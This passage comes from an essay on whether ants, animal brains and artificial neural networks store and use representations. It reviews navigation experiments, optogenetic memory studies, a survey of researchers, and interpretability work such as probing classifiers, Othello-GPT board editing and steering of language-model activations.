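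The ant *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia. It wanders for tens or hundreds of metres looking for dead insects, then runs straight back to a tiny nest hole. It gets its direction from the sky, keeps track of how far it walks, and combines the two into a home vector.

In *Calibration of vector navigation in desert ants*, Collett, Collett and Wehner (1999) trained ants to fetch food from the end of a 15 m channel. They carried 21 ants from the feeder to open ground elsewhere and released them. The ants ran parallel to the channel, in the direction that would have taken them home from the feeder, and covered 11.1 m on average before they began searching for the nest.

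The dead-reckoning robot makes the same kind of mistake when someone lifts it. The ants stopped well short of 15 m, as they usually do after a straight trip along a channel, so their vector is less exact than the robot's. But nothing at the release site could have shown them where to run. They could use the sky as a compass, but they would still need to know which direction to take.

Ants also store places for longer than a single trip. After training ants for several days, Collett and his co-authors shortened the channel and turned it by 38°, so the ants came out onto open ground at an unfamiliar spot. The ants changed course and headed roughly for the feeder's usual position. Collett and his co-authors explain this as the ant subtracting its own position from the feeder's stored position. Suppose the feeder is 15 m east of the nest and an ant comes out 4 m east and 3 m north of the nest.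 Then (15, 0) − (4, 3) = (11, −3), so the ant should go 11 m east and 3 m south. On this account the ant uses a lasting record of the feeder's position and a running record of its own.

Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether ants measure distance by their strides. The researchers caught ants that had walked 10 m along a channel to a feeder. They glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs short. Then they released the ants in a longer channel and noted where each one stopped running and began to search. The average distances, with 25 ants in each group, were as follows.

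| Legs on the way home | Start of search, legs altered at the feeder | Start of search, after a later outward trip on the same legs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10.20 m | – |
| On stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Feet removed | 6.95 m | 9.55 m |
| Cut halfway up the shin | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

Once an ant had walked out on its altered legs, its outward and homeward strides matched again and it searched in about the right place, as the last column shows. The operations had therefore not simply made the ants run too far or give up early.

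Changing the dead reckoner's wheels at the far end of its trip would have a similar effect. If each turn of the old wheels covered 1 m and each turn of the new ones covers 1.5 m, a robot that drove out 10 m will count ten turns on the way home and drive 15 m. A pure count of strides does not explain the ants' errors as neatly. High-speed video suggested that stilts should have lengthened the run home by about 32%, but it grew by 50%. *Two distance memories in desert ants* explains that ants also measure distance by how the ground appears to move past their eyes. It appears to move more slowly from stilts, which might account for some of the extra distance, although earlier experiments had found that this measure has little influence.

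### When the vector is wrong

An ant's home vector can outweigh what its senses detect. Ant nests give off a plume of carbon dioxide that nearby ants can follow to the entrance. In *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026) let ants run the first 2 m of a 12 m home vector, then put them down half a metre downwind of their own nest. More than 90% ignored the plume and walked away from the nest, in the direction of the remaining 10 m. Of the ants that had run the whole vector, 97% followed the plume. Even after two hours in the desert sun, which killed 14 ants, 76% of the survivors with a remaining vector did not go to the nest.

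This makes sense if the vector stands for the distance home, because other colonies' nests also give off carbon dioxide and their residents attack intruders. The vector therefore affects how the ant responds to a smell as well as setting its course, which makes it harder to dismiss as one step in a fixed sequence from walking out to walking back.

The ants treated distance differently once they were searching. If an ant had run off its vector and then wandered 10 m from where it began to search, it usually followed a plume. In this condition 70% of ants entered their own nest, and a third of those released beside a foreign nest went in and were attacked. Spehr and colleagues leave open whether ants have separate vectors for homing and searching or use a single vector differently in the two situations.

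When ants can't find the nest, they search in widening loops, much like the dead reckoner with the simple repair, which drives in a spiral when it finds no current. But ants also adjust the vector itself. In *Calibration processes in desert ant navigation*, Wehner, Gallizzi and colleagues (2002) put a feeder 5 m south of a nest. Each time an ant reached it, they carried the ant 7.5 m east in the dark and released it to walk home. On the first trip the ants ran north, following their vector, and then had to search, because the nest lay about 56° to the west of that course. Within four trips the ants had shifted their course towards the nest, but only by about 10° on average. Even after more than 50 trips, they hadn't learned to run straight there. A single trip home without interference brought their course back towards north.

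These ants' behaviour partly fits the strong sense of use. When the vector leads them somewhere other than the nest, they use it differently next time, much as the robot with the more elaborate repair does. The adjustment is small and may be a fixed routine, so it would go too far to say that the ant thinks its vector is mistaken. The evidence for use in the weak sense is much clearer.

### Holding a place or a song in memory

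*Neural Representations Observed* (Thomson and Piccinini, 2018) reviews experiments in which researchers, unlike those in the ant experiments, recorded from the brain while an animal kept something in mind. In one task, a monkey stares at the centre of a screen while a spot flashes elsewhere. After a delay, it earns a reward by looking where the spot was. Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, keep firing through the delay, and each does so for spots in a particular region of the screen.

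This firing might have reflected a plan to move the eyes rather than a memory of the spot. To tell the two apart, researchers trained monkeys to look in the opposite direction on some trials. During the delay, firing depended on the position of the spot in 59% of the cells studied and on the coming movement in 25%. Damage to one side of the prefrontal cortex made monkeys worse at looking towards remembered spots on the opposite side, but they could still look at spots that stayed on the screen. The stored content here lasts only seconds and is carried by the cells' continued firing.

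Songbirds store a target for much longer. A young bird listens to an adult's song, and in some species months pass before it begins to practise. It starts by babbling and gradually matches its song more closely to the adult's. A bird that goes deaf before practising never learns to reproduce the song, because it cannot compare its own singing with the song it remembers. Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Inception of Memories That Guide Vocal Learning in the Songbird*, implanted part of such a target. They used pulses of light to activate a pathway into a song area in the brains of young zebra finches that had no adult to learn from. Birds that received longer pulses grew up to sing longer syllables.

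A practising bird detects errors in its song by comparing the song with a memory, but it has no way to find out whether the memory is accurate. A finch with an implanted target will practise to match it as diligently as any other finch. So even an animal that constantly corrects itself need not use its stored content in the strong sense.

### Switching on memories in mice

Ramirez and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used mice whose brain cells became sensitive to light if those cells were active during a period the researchers chose. While a mouse explored box A, this happened to the active cells in part of its hippocampus, a brain area that mammals need to form new long-term memories. The next day the researchers shocked the mouse's feet in box B while shining light on those cells. When the mouse returned to box A, it froze in fear, although it had never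 been shocked there. It showed no such fear in a new box, C.

Activity in the labelled cells evidently took the place of box A while the mouse was learning to be afraid. If the activity stands for box A, that would explain why the mouse later feared that box and not box C, so this is use in the weak sense. The result doesn't show exactly what the cells stand for, since activity that stood only for the smell of box A could have had the same effect. It also doesn't show where the memory is stored. Thomson and Piccinini point out that long-term memories lie in lasting changes to the connections between cells, whereas the light made the cells themselves fire.

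A related experiment shows that a memory can stay stored even when the animal can't use it. Ryan and colleagues (2015), in *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, gave mice a shock in a box and then a drug that stops the brain from strengthening new memories. Back in the box, the mice showed little fear. But when the researchers shone light on cells that had been active during the shock, the mice froze. Some trace of the memory had apparently survived the drug, though the sight and smell of the box no longer activated it. In Baker and colleagues' terms, the mice still had the content but no longer used it.

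In *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, Robinson and colleagues (2020) changed what mice did from moment to moment by activating place cells, which are cells in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. The mice ran along a virtual corridor and licked a spout at a certain point to get a reward. The researchers mapped where individual cells fired, then used a laser to activate a small group of them. When they activated cells for the reward site while a mouse was elsewhere, it licked more, as if it had arrived. Activating cells for the start of the corridor made mice more likely to run past the reward site.

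The two groups of cells had different effects, each suited to a different place, so this is better evidence about content than freezing alone. But it concerns an occurrent state. The mouse's response depended both on where its brain represented it as being, which the laser changed, and on whatever it had stored about where to find the reward, which the laser did not change.

Place cells can also become active for places where the animal is not. In *Volitional Activation of Remote Place Representations with a Hippocampal Brain–Machine Interface*, Lai and colleagues (2023) used a computer to work out which place the activity of a rat's hippocampal cells corresponded to. The computer then moved the rat, or an object, to that place in a virtual arena. Rats learned to get rewards by producing activity for distant goals, and could hold it for several seconds. This shows that the rats could bring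 back activity for a place without going there. It does not show how the rat's own brain would use that activity, because the computer used it to produce the movement.

### Whether anyone has observed a representation

Thomson and Piccinini conclude that neuroscientists now observe and manipulate neural representations, just as they do neurons, rather than merely supposing that they exist. The two set out three criteria for a state that represents how things are. A signal must carry information about something outside the system, it must belong to a range of similar signals that map systematically onto a range of similar conditions, and the system must use such signals to guide behaviour. Thomson and Piccinini hold that experiments have shown many times that neural signals meet these criteria, in different animals and with independent methods.

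The criteria fit the monkeys' prefrontal cells well, but they leave out part of the pair's definition, which is teleosemantic and requires that producing the signal be a function of the system. Electrodes do not record functions, so researchers have to infer them from what evolution or learning favoured. Laboratories directly observe a signal that carries information and that the animal uses. This is enough to show weak use, but establishing the exact content takes further argument, as it does with the frog.

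Facchin's reply, *Neural Representations Unobserved*, argues that nobody has observed a structural representation in the brain, meaning one that works like a map, with parts that correspond to parts of its target. He argues that a single cell's response has no obvious parts to match with parts of the world. Larger areas of the brain often look like maps, as when neighbouring cells respond to touch on neighbouring patches of skin. But if someone could rearrange these cells and keep all their connections, the animal would presumably behave as before, so their layout does not guide behaviour.

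Both sides appeal to the same experiment, in which Hartmann and colleagues (2016) gave rats infrared sensors connected to the touch area of the brain. Facchin stresses that the rats learned to use the sensors whether or not the connections matched the layout of the area, although they learned faster when the connections did match. Thomson and Piccinini stress that scrambling the connections after a rat had learned to use the sensors left it disoriented. These findings are compatible because the rat needs each signal to keep its link to a direction, wherever in the brain the signal arrives.

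Place cells are a harder case for Facchin, because cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another, so their connections seem to reflect how the places are arranged. He answers that place cells also respond to smells, textures and the timing of events, so they do not match places one to one. But a group of cells can single out a place even if each cell alone is ambiguous. Suppose one cell fires at the door and at the smell of mint, and another at the door and at the smell of coffee. If both fire and only one smell is present, the animal is probably at the door. Facchin could accept this and still deny that the group is a map, since its parts do not stand for parts of the room.

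Facchin agrees that similarities among the responses a brain region can produce often mirror similarities among their causes. However, the region can produce only one response at a time, so he denies that the responses are parts of a single vehicle. The dead reckoner's registers also hold only one pair of numbers at a time. Its vector still has a definite content because different numbers correspond systematically to different positions, which is all that Thomson and Piccinini require. Facchin allows that this kind of match might fix the content of representations that are not maps. So he may be right that nobody has found a map in the brain, but it would not follow that nobody has found a representation that guides behaviour.

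### Memory traces without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin have a more basic objection. In *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013) and *Evolving Enactivism* (2017), they accept that experience leaves lasting traces in the brain but deny that these traces must carry content. One thing can vary reliably with another without being true or false of it. On their view, content in this sense comes only with language and similar social practices. Animals without these can still direct their behaviour at particular targets, because evolution has shaped them to deal with certain things.

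The false memory in mice is easy to describe in their terms. Box A activates certain cells. The shocks linked those cells to others that produce fear, so box A now produces fear. This account refers to a trace and predicts the freezing without mentioning content.

Desert ants are a harder case. An ant that someone has carried sideways and an ant on stilts both search in the wrong place. The carried ant's vector was false from the moment it was released, though its legs and steering worked perfectly. The vector of the ant on stilts was right at the start and became less accurate with every stride, because each stride covered more ground than the ant's brain allowed for. If we explain these errors in terms of content, we can say what was wrong in each case and when. Hutto and Myin could say that an inner quantity failed to correspond to the ant's position, at once in the first ant and gradually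 in the second, and that both ants missed their target. This describes the facts equally well, but it relies on a quantity that ought to match the ant's position and sometimes doesn't, which is very close to content as teleosemantic theories define it. For simple animals, the dispute seems to be largely about whether a failure to match should be called false.

It does not affect the evidence for storage. Hutto and Myin agree with Thomson and Piccinini that something lasting inside the animal connects earlier events to its current behaviour.

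### What 736 researchers said

Thomson and Piccinini also say that experimental neuroscientists agree that signals meeting their criteria are representations. Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers for *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*. They sent 14,338 emails, mainly to academics in the United States, and advertised on blogs, mailing lists and social media. The survey drew 736 complete responses and, after some exclusions, the analysis covered those from neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

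Each participant read four short accounts of experiments in which someone views pictures of things such as faces and houses while scientists record brain activity. After each account, participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree), that the brain's response represents the pictures, is about them, identifies them, carries information about them, responds to them or processes them. Favela and Machery gave different participants different versions of three of the accounts and used the fourth to ask about error.

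| What the account tested | Effect on neuroscientists and psychologists |
|---|---|
| A single cell or a whole brain area | Almost none |
| A response to faces only, or to houses too | More agreement overall when it was to faces only; for "represents", a clear effect only among psychologists |
| A correlation alone, or a response that also plays a part in a larger network | No detectable effect on "represents" |
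| A face area that responds once to a house | Reluctance to say that it misrepresents the house |

Large majorities in all three fields said that cognition involves representations. Yet when neuroscientists and psychologists were asked whether a particular brain response represents the picture, their average answer was "neither agree nor disagree". They agreed much more readily that the brain responds to the picture, processes it or carries information about it. The ratings clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposing camps. Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would treat the six descriptions alike and would be willing to speak of misrepresentation, but both predictions were wrong.

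Favela and Machery infer that the concept is imprecise, at least among neuroscientists and psychologists. The result for the larger network is especially hard to reconcile with the view that scientists share a concept based on use. The reluctance to attribute error fits poorly with the view, held by most philosophers, that nothing counts as a representation unless it can misrepresent. Philosophers in the survey were somewhat more willing to call the response to the house an error. Favela and Machery suggest either making the concept more precise or dropping it and describing the brain in terms of causes and information, but they do not choose between these options.

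Neutral answers may also reflect good judgement. The accounts did not include the effects of stimulating or silencing the cells, so a careful reader might well decline to say what the response represented. Similarly, a single response to a house could be an error, random noise or a sign that the area responds to more than faces.

The philosophers Rosa Cao and Frances Egan and the neuroscientist John Krakauer have replied to Favela and Machery, and their earlier work bears on how to read the results. In *A Teleosemantic Approach to Information in the Brain* (2012), Cao argued that a single neuron has little or no access to information about the outside world, and that representing the world requires a receiver at the level of the whole organism. If she is right, participants had good reason to hesitate over a recording from one cell. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack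 and Krakauer argued that the best explanations of cognition appeal to whole populations of neurons, whose patterns of activity form a space of representations. On that view, participants should have treated a cell and an area differently, and their failure to do so looks like a gap in their understanding.

Egan's idea that content is a gloss, tied to the ability scientists want to explain, suggests another explanation. The survey's accounts described which pictures the brain responded to but mostly left out what the person was trying to do, so participants had little basis for a gloss. This explanation fits the account of the larger network less well, because that account did suggest a role in recognising faces.

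The survey is good evidence that many brain scientists do not share a clear concept of representation. It cannot show whether brains contain representations, because it only examines how scientists use the term. Its examples came from perception, where the face or house was in view and a description in terms of causes leaves little out. None of them involved an animal acting on something absent. Asking the same researchers about the displaced ants or the mice in box A would help to show whether their doubts extend to memory.

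## Experiments that read and change a network's activity

Researchers can record every activation in an artificial neural network, change any of them to any value and run the network again on the same input. In an animal, they can record from only a small share of the brain cells at once. Testing whether an internal state guides behaviour is therefore much easier in an artificial network, although the results can still be misleading.

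### Reading a property with a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry information about which words are nouns and which are verbs. The researcher runs thousands of sentences through the model, records the list of numbers that one layer produces for each word, and labels each list "noun" or "verb". The researcher then trains a small separate model, the probe, to predict the labels from the lists, while keeping the language model's own weights fixed. The simplest probes are linear. They multiply each number by a weight, add up the results, and output "noun" if the total is above zero and "verb" if it is below.

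If the probe also does well on new sentences, the activations carry information about the property. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews reasons not to conclude more than this. A powerful enough probe could work out the grammar itself from activations that record only the words. Even a network with random weights preserves enough information about its input for a probe to do better than chance. The network also may not use the information the probe finds, just as the beacon follower does not use registers that only maintenance staff can read.

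In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks, one of several checks on probes developed around that time. A control task gives each word an arbitrary label that a probe can learn only by memorising. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 97% on nouns and verbs but also 92% on arbitrary labels, its selectivity is 5 points, and the 97% is weak evidence about the network. Linear probes tend to be more selective than complicated ones.

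In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Belinkov and Eduard Hovy tested whether networks hold information that does not help with their task. They trained networks on data in which every example had the same value for some property, so the property could not help. Probes could sometimes still read the property from these networks' activations.

A more direct test is to erase the information and see whether the network does worse. For an activation vector h and a probe direction w of length 1, the edited vector is

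h′ = h − (h·w)w

With h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the product h·w is 2, so h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The probe's total for the edited vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, and the same edit gives zero for every other word. Since a new probe may find the property along another direction, researchers repeat the step until no linear probe can detect it. Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this method in 2020 and found that a probe's accuracy on a property was a poor guide to how much erasing that property worsened the model's predictions.

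Erasing information from a network can show that the network depends on it. Replacing one value with another and checking whether the output changes to match is a more revealing test. The best-known experiment of this kind used a board game.

### Learning Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc may change colour many times in a game. The legal moves depend on the colours of discs across the board.

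In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a network with the same general design as a language model, to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Its main training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, with no description of the board or the rules. The network's top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% afterwards. The researchers also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its predictions were illegal just 0.02% of the time on games that were not in its training data, so memorised games cannot explain its success.

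The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for about 47% of squares. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20%, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of units were wrong for only 1.7% of squares when reading from the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This difference suggests that training had made the state of the board available in the activations, and that the probes were not simply computing it from the moves.

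### Changing one square

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by editing its activations. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on square E6. A program calculates how slightly changing each activation would affect that reading, then shifts the activations in small steps until the probe reads a black disc. The rest of the network then runs as usual. Editing one layer was not enough, because the next layer partly restored the original disc from activations that the edit had not changed, so the researchers repeated the edit in each later layer.

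In Othello, if a row has one of the player's own discs, then one of the opponent's, then an empty square, the player can move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If an edit turns the middle disc into the player's own, there is nothing left to trap in that row, so the move should disappear from the predictions unless it is legal for some other reason.

Li and colleagues tried this on 1,000 boards, changing one square on each. They compared the N legal moves on each edited board with the network's top N predictions, and counted as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it left out. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the edited boards. After the edits, the average fell to 0.12. Because both lists have N moves, each illegal move included means a legal one was left out, so any board with errors has at least two.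 The predictions were therefore exactly right for at least 94% of the boards.

Another 1,000 edits produced boards that could never arise in legal play, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned the right moves for these boards from games that contained them, so it must combine information about separate squares in a way that also works for new combinations.

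The researchers also measured how much changing each square affected a particular predicted move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In another network, trained on championship games between people, many other squares mattered too. This makes sense, since experts consider much more than legality when choosing a move.

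These results are excellent evidence of use in the weak sense, because the predictions change as they should if the edited state stands for a disc on that square. They do not show whether the state stands for a disc or for a fact about the list of moves. The state is also occurrent. The network derives the board from the list of moves, which stays in its input throughout the game. Only the weights, which enable it to do this, last from one game to the next.

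### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded from the poor performance of their linear probes that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network and found that the form was simple. The network tracked whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than whether it was black or white, which the earlier probes had been trained to detect.

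Suppose one activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc then produces +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from this number with a weight of 1, but it fails for colour because no fixed weight works for both players' turns. Linear probes correctly classified up to 99.6% of squares as "mine" or "yours", compared with about 75% by colour.

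The simpler code also made the activations easier to edit. Nanda and colleagues added a fixed vector to them to shift the representation of a square towards "mine", "yours" or "empty". Changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and removing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 replication, found the linear code even in a network with a single layer. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board without labelled examples, and strong similarities between the board features learned by different models.

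The early linear probes failed to find information that was present in the network because the researchers had not thought to look for it in the terms the network used. A negative probing result can therefore be weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where their probes could first read the whole board correctly. This suggests that the network doesn't always work out its moves from the complete board. Late in the game, most empty squares may be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions late in the game, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, and an edit can show that one of them works without showing that the network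 depends on it every time.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding proposes three criteria for deciding whether a network's activations represent a property of its input. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. If the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation might be that its activations misrepresent "waltzes" as a verb. The criteria can be used to test this explanation.

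A successful probe is enough to meet the information criterion. To test whether the network uses the information, Harding asks whether it performs worse when a researcher reduces the information and leaves everything else unchanged. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so the edit has to make every plausible probe less certain. For example, an edit that lowers a probe's probability for "verb" from 95% to 60% raises its uncertainty from 0.29 to 0.97 bits. Leaving everything else unchanged is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. An edit meant to erase whether "man" is singular in "the man with the children waves at us" might also disturb the information about which noun is the subject. If BERT then chose the wrong verb form, either change could be the cause.

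A test for misrepresentation changes what a state indicates. If a researcher changes BERT's state for "waltzes" from "verb" to "noun" and BERT then wrongly accepts the sentence, this is good evidence that the misrepresentation caused the mistake. Yetman, whose four conditions overlap with the other two criteria, leaves misrepresentation out because it explains nothing by itself. The test is still useful for questions about guidance, because a network may do worse after an edit for many reasons, but far fewer would make its output match the false content that the edit introduced.

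Harding specifies the network's task in advance and does not try to settle whether that task concerns the world or only text. Harding's criteria can therefore show that a network uses a state as information about some property, but they do not settle questions about selected functions, on which teleosemantic theories depend.

### Testing for beliefs

Having a belief seems to require more than representing a disc or a noun. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an inner state that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses in generating text. They set out four requirements, which a state can meet to different degrees. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four on language models that generate one token at a time. They applied linear probes, with controls, to the residual stream,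 which is the running vector that each layer adds to, and to the outputs of single attention heads, which move information between tokens.

| Requirement | What it demands | What Mendozza and Søgaard found |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs | Strong in large models |
| Coherence | The state treats a sentence and its negation as opposites, and rephrased sentences alike | Moderate |
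| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers, people and so on | Consistent directions when the probes learned from varied data |
| Use | The model relies on the state as one would rely on a belief | Steering along the probe's direction reliably changed behaviour |

Herrmann and Levinstein wanted several requirements because earlier researchers had relied on one at a time. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and got high accuracy. But when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

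Later work by Bürger and colleagues suggests a reason. They found two directions related to truth, one that works for all statements and one that reverses when a statement contains a negation. Suppose the activity along both directions is +1 for true affirmative statements and −1 for false ones. For negated statements, the values along the first stay the same, but those along the second switch sign. A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish the two directions. If it adds the two values, it gets +2 or −2 for affirmative statements but 0 for every negated one. If it gives the second direction more weight, it gets the negated statements wrong.

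Coherence alone does not show that a direction in a network's activity tracks truth. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used a method that needs no labels to search for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein objected that other properties, such as being believed by most Westerners, could fit this pattern nearly as well as truth.

Use is the hardest requirement to test. If a researcher changes a state for "people" from plural to singular, the model should write "is" instead of "are", but the effects of changing a belief depend on the model's other states and aims. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain. If someone shifts the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, the model might recommend the newspaper. That would be better evidence of use than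 a changed answer to a true-or-false question, because the altered state would have been part of the model's practical reasoning.

Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results fit some standard theories of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists hold that a belief is whatever state plays the right causal role, so a state that is both accurate and used meets much of their standard. The result on uniformity is harder to interpret, because a probe trained on varied data can find a direction that works for many subjects even if the model relies on different directions for different subjects. The state marks a sentence as true or false while the model is processing it, so it is closer to a passing judgement than to a standing belief, which would have to last in the weights.

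### Steering with emotions and rival answers

Steering means changing a model's activations as it runs, usually by adding a vector. If h is an activation vector and v is a direction for happiness, the edited vector is h + αv, where α sets the strength of the edit. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, used this method to study how a language model tracks a story's mood. After each sentence, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. Linear probes could predict these ratings from activations recorded at the end of the sentence, even when the input contained no question about emotions.

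Steering towards an emotion shifted the ratings towards it. The effects were more orderly than they would be if the vector simply made high numbers more likely. Emotions far apart in the model's ratings also tended to be far apart in its activations, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances, and this layout helped predict the effects of steering. The states seem to represent the mood of the story, and the experiment is not evidence that the model feels anything. The evidence of use would be even stronger if steering also changed how the model continued the story or explained why a character ran away.

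Other vectors direct what a model does. If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, certain attention heads produce similar outputs whatever the words are. In 2024, Todd and colleagues averaged these outputs to get what they call a function vector. When they added it to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model often did the task. The same vector leads to different words for different inputs, so it is a good candidate for what Ward calls a directive representation.

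Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied cases where two answers compete. For example, they told Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat made the Infiniti QX, and then asked who made it (the right answer is Nissan). To find out which answer was stronger in a model, they took an activation and substituted it for the "x" in a separate run of the model on the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. They did this for every layer and every step of the model's reasoning. If 20 activations yielded Nissan 12 times and Fiat 5 times, the scores would be 0.6 and 0.25, and Nissan would lead by 0.35.

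Changes to the prompt, such as naming a more or less reliable source, affected this lead, and the lead predicted the final answer. When the researchers strengthened one of the two candidates, they steered the answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these states beliefs, but their measure detects a concept, not a whole claim. An activation that yields "Fiat" might represent Fiat itself, the claim that Fiat made the car, or the claim that it did not. Averaging over the whole reasoning reduces the influence of passing mentions, but a model that spent several sentences rejecting Fiat could still get a high score for Fiat. The steering results are good evidence that states that represent the candidates help determine the answer. Calling those states beliefs would require further tests, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's test for coherence.

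### When an intervention misleads

An edit can change behaviour in the expected way without revealing how the network normally works. A strong edit can push the activations to values that no ordinary input produces, and what the later layers compute from these values may have little to do with their usual operation. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping edits within the normal range and comparing their effects with those of random changes of the same size. The impossible Othello boards were also far from anything in training, but the network's predictions for them followed the rules, which would be unlikely if the edits had merely damaged the network.

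Even an edit of moderate size can work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Suppose the beacon follower has a register that tracks how far east of the dock it is, but nothing in the robot reads this register. The robot also has a spare steering input that normally stays at zero but would turn the robot west if raised. An engineer adds the two values together, and a probe can read the robot's position from the sum because the spare input is normally zero. If the engineer then raises the sum by raising both values equally, the robot turns west, just as it should if it had drifted further east. The edit works only through the spare input. The robot normally steers by the beacon, although the result suggests that it steers by its position.

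Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that edits to language models can create this kind of illusion. The robot's engineer could detect the illusion by changing each part separately, because changing the register alone would have no effect. Knowing which parts to separate is harder in a network with thousands of activations per layer.

Removing parts of a network can also mislead, because the effect of removing one part depends on which others remain. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) examined models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether one thing is to the left of another. Switching off at most 27 attention heads, 2.3% of those in the part of the model that produces text, reduced performance to less than 10% of its original level. But switching off only the most important head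 pushed the performance measure below zero, because nothing counteracted other heads that were pushing towards the opposite answer. Switching off a few more heads brought the measure back to about zero.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a May 2026 paper, found that several circuits (small sets of connected parts) with little in common could each account for the same behaviour of a language model. Even circuits that had seemed to be the standard explanation of a behaviour had no indispensable part. A circuit that researchers find therefore matters to the behaviour, but may not be the only mechanism that can produce it.

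Failed edits are even harder to interpret. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, lists common assumptions behind steering, including that each concept has a single direction, that the direction is the same in every context, and that it lies in one layer. If any of these is false, steering may fail even though the model represents and uses the concept.

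### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that tests on activations are too coarse to show that a model has beliefs. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A builder may believe a job will cost £10,000 but plan on £12,000 because running out of money would be a disaster. The higher figure guides the builder's decisions and has to fit with the rest of the plan, so it could pass many of the tests for belief.

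The two states differ in what can change them. The builder's belief should change with new evidence about prices but not with the consequences of being wrong, while the accepted figure may change when only those consequences do. A probe trained on true and false sentences cannot reveal this difference. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start from behaviour in many settings, varying the evidence and the stakes separately, and to use internal tests alongside. They compare this to a 2017 argument by John Krakauer and colleagues that neuroscientists cannot understand the brain without careful study of behaviour.

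This is a good objection to calling a state a belief on the basis of a few probes and edits. It is less of a problem for claims about guidance, since an accepted figure guides behaviour just as a believed one does. Behavioural tests alone cannot distinguish the robot that calculates its bets on the ramp from the one that looks them up in a table, so they work best together with tests of internal states. A researcher could edit a model's state for the safe dose of a medicine, then ask about the dose in a quiz and in a hospital setting to see whether the edit has the same effect in both.

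### Monitoring an inner state

The best of these experiments show that a network uses its internal representations in the weak sense. But none of the edits to Othello-GPT required the network to treat its representation of the board as something that could be wrong.

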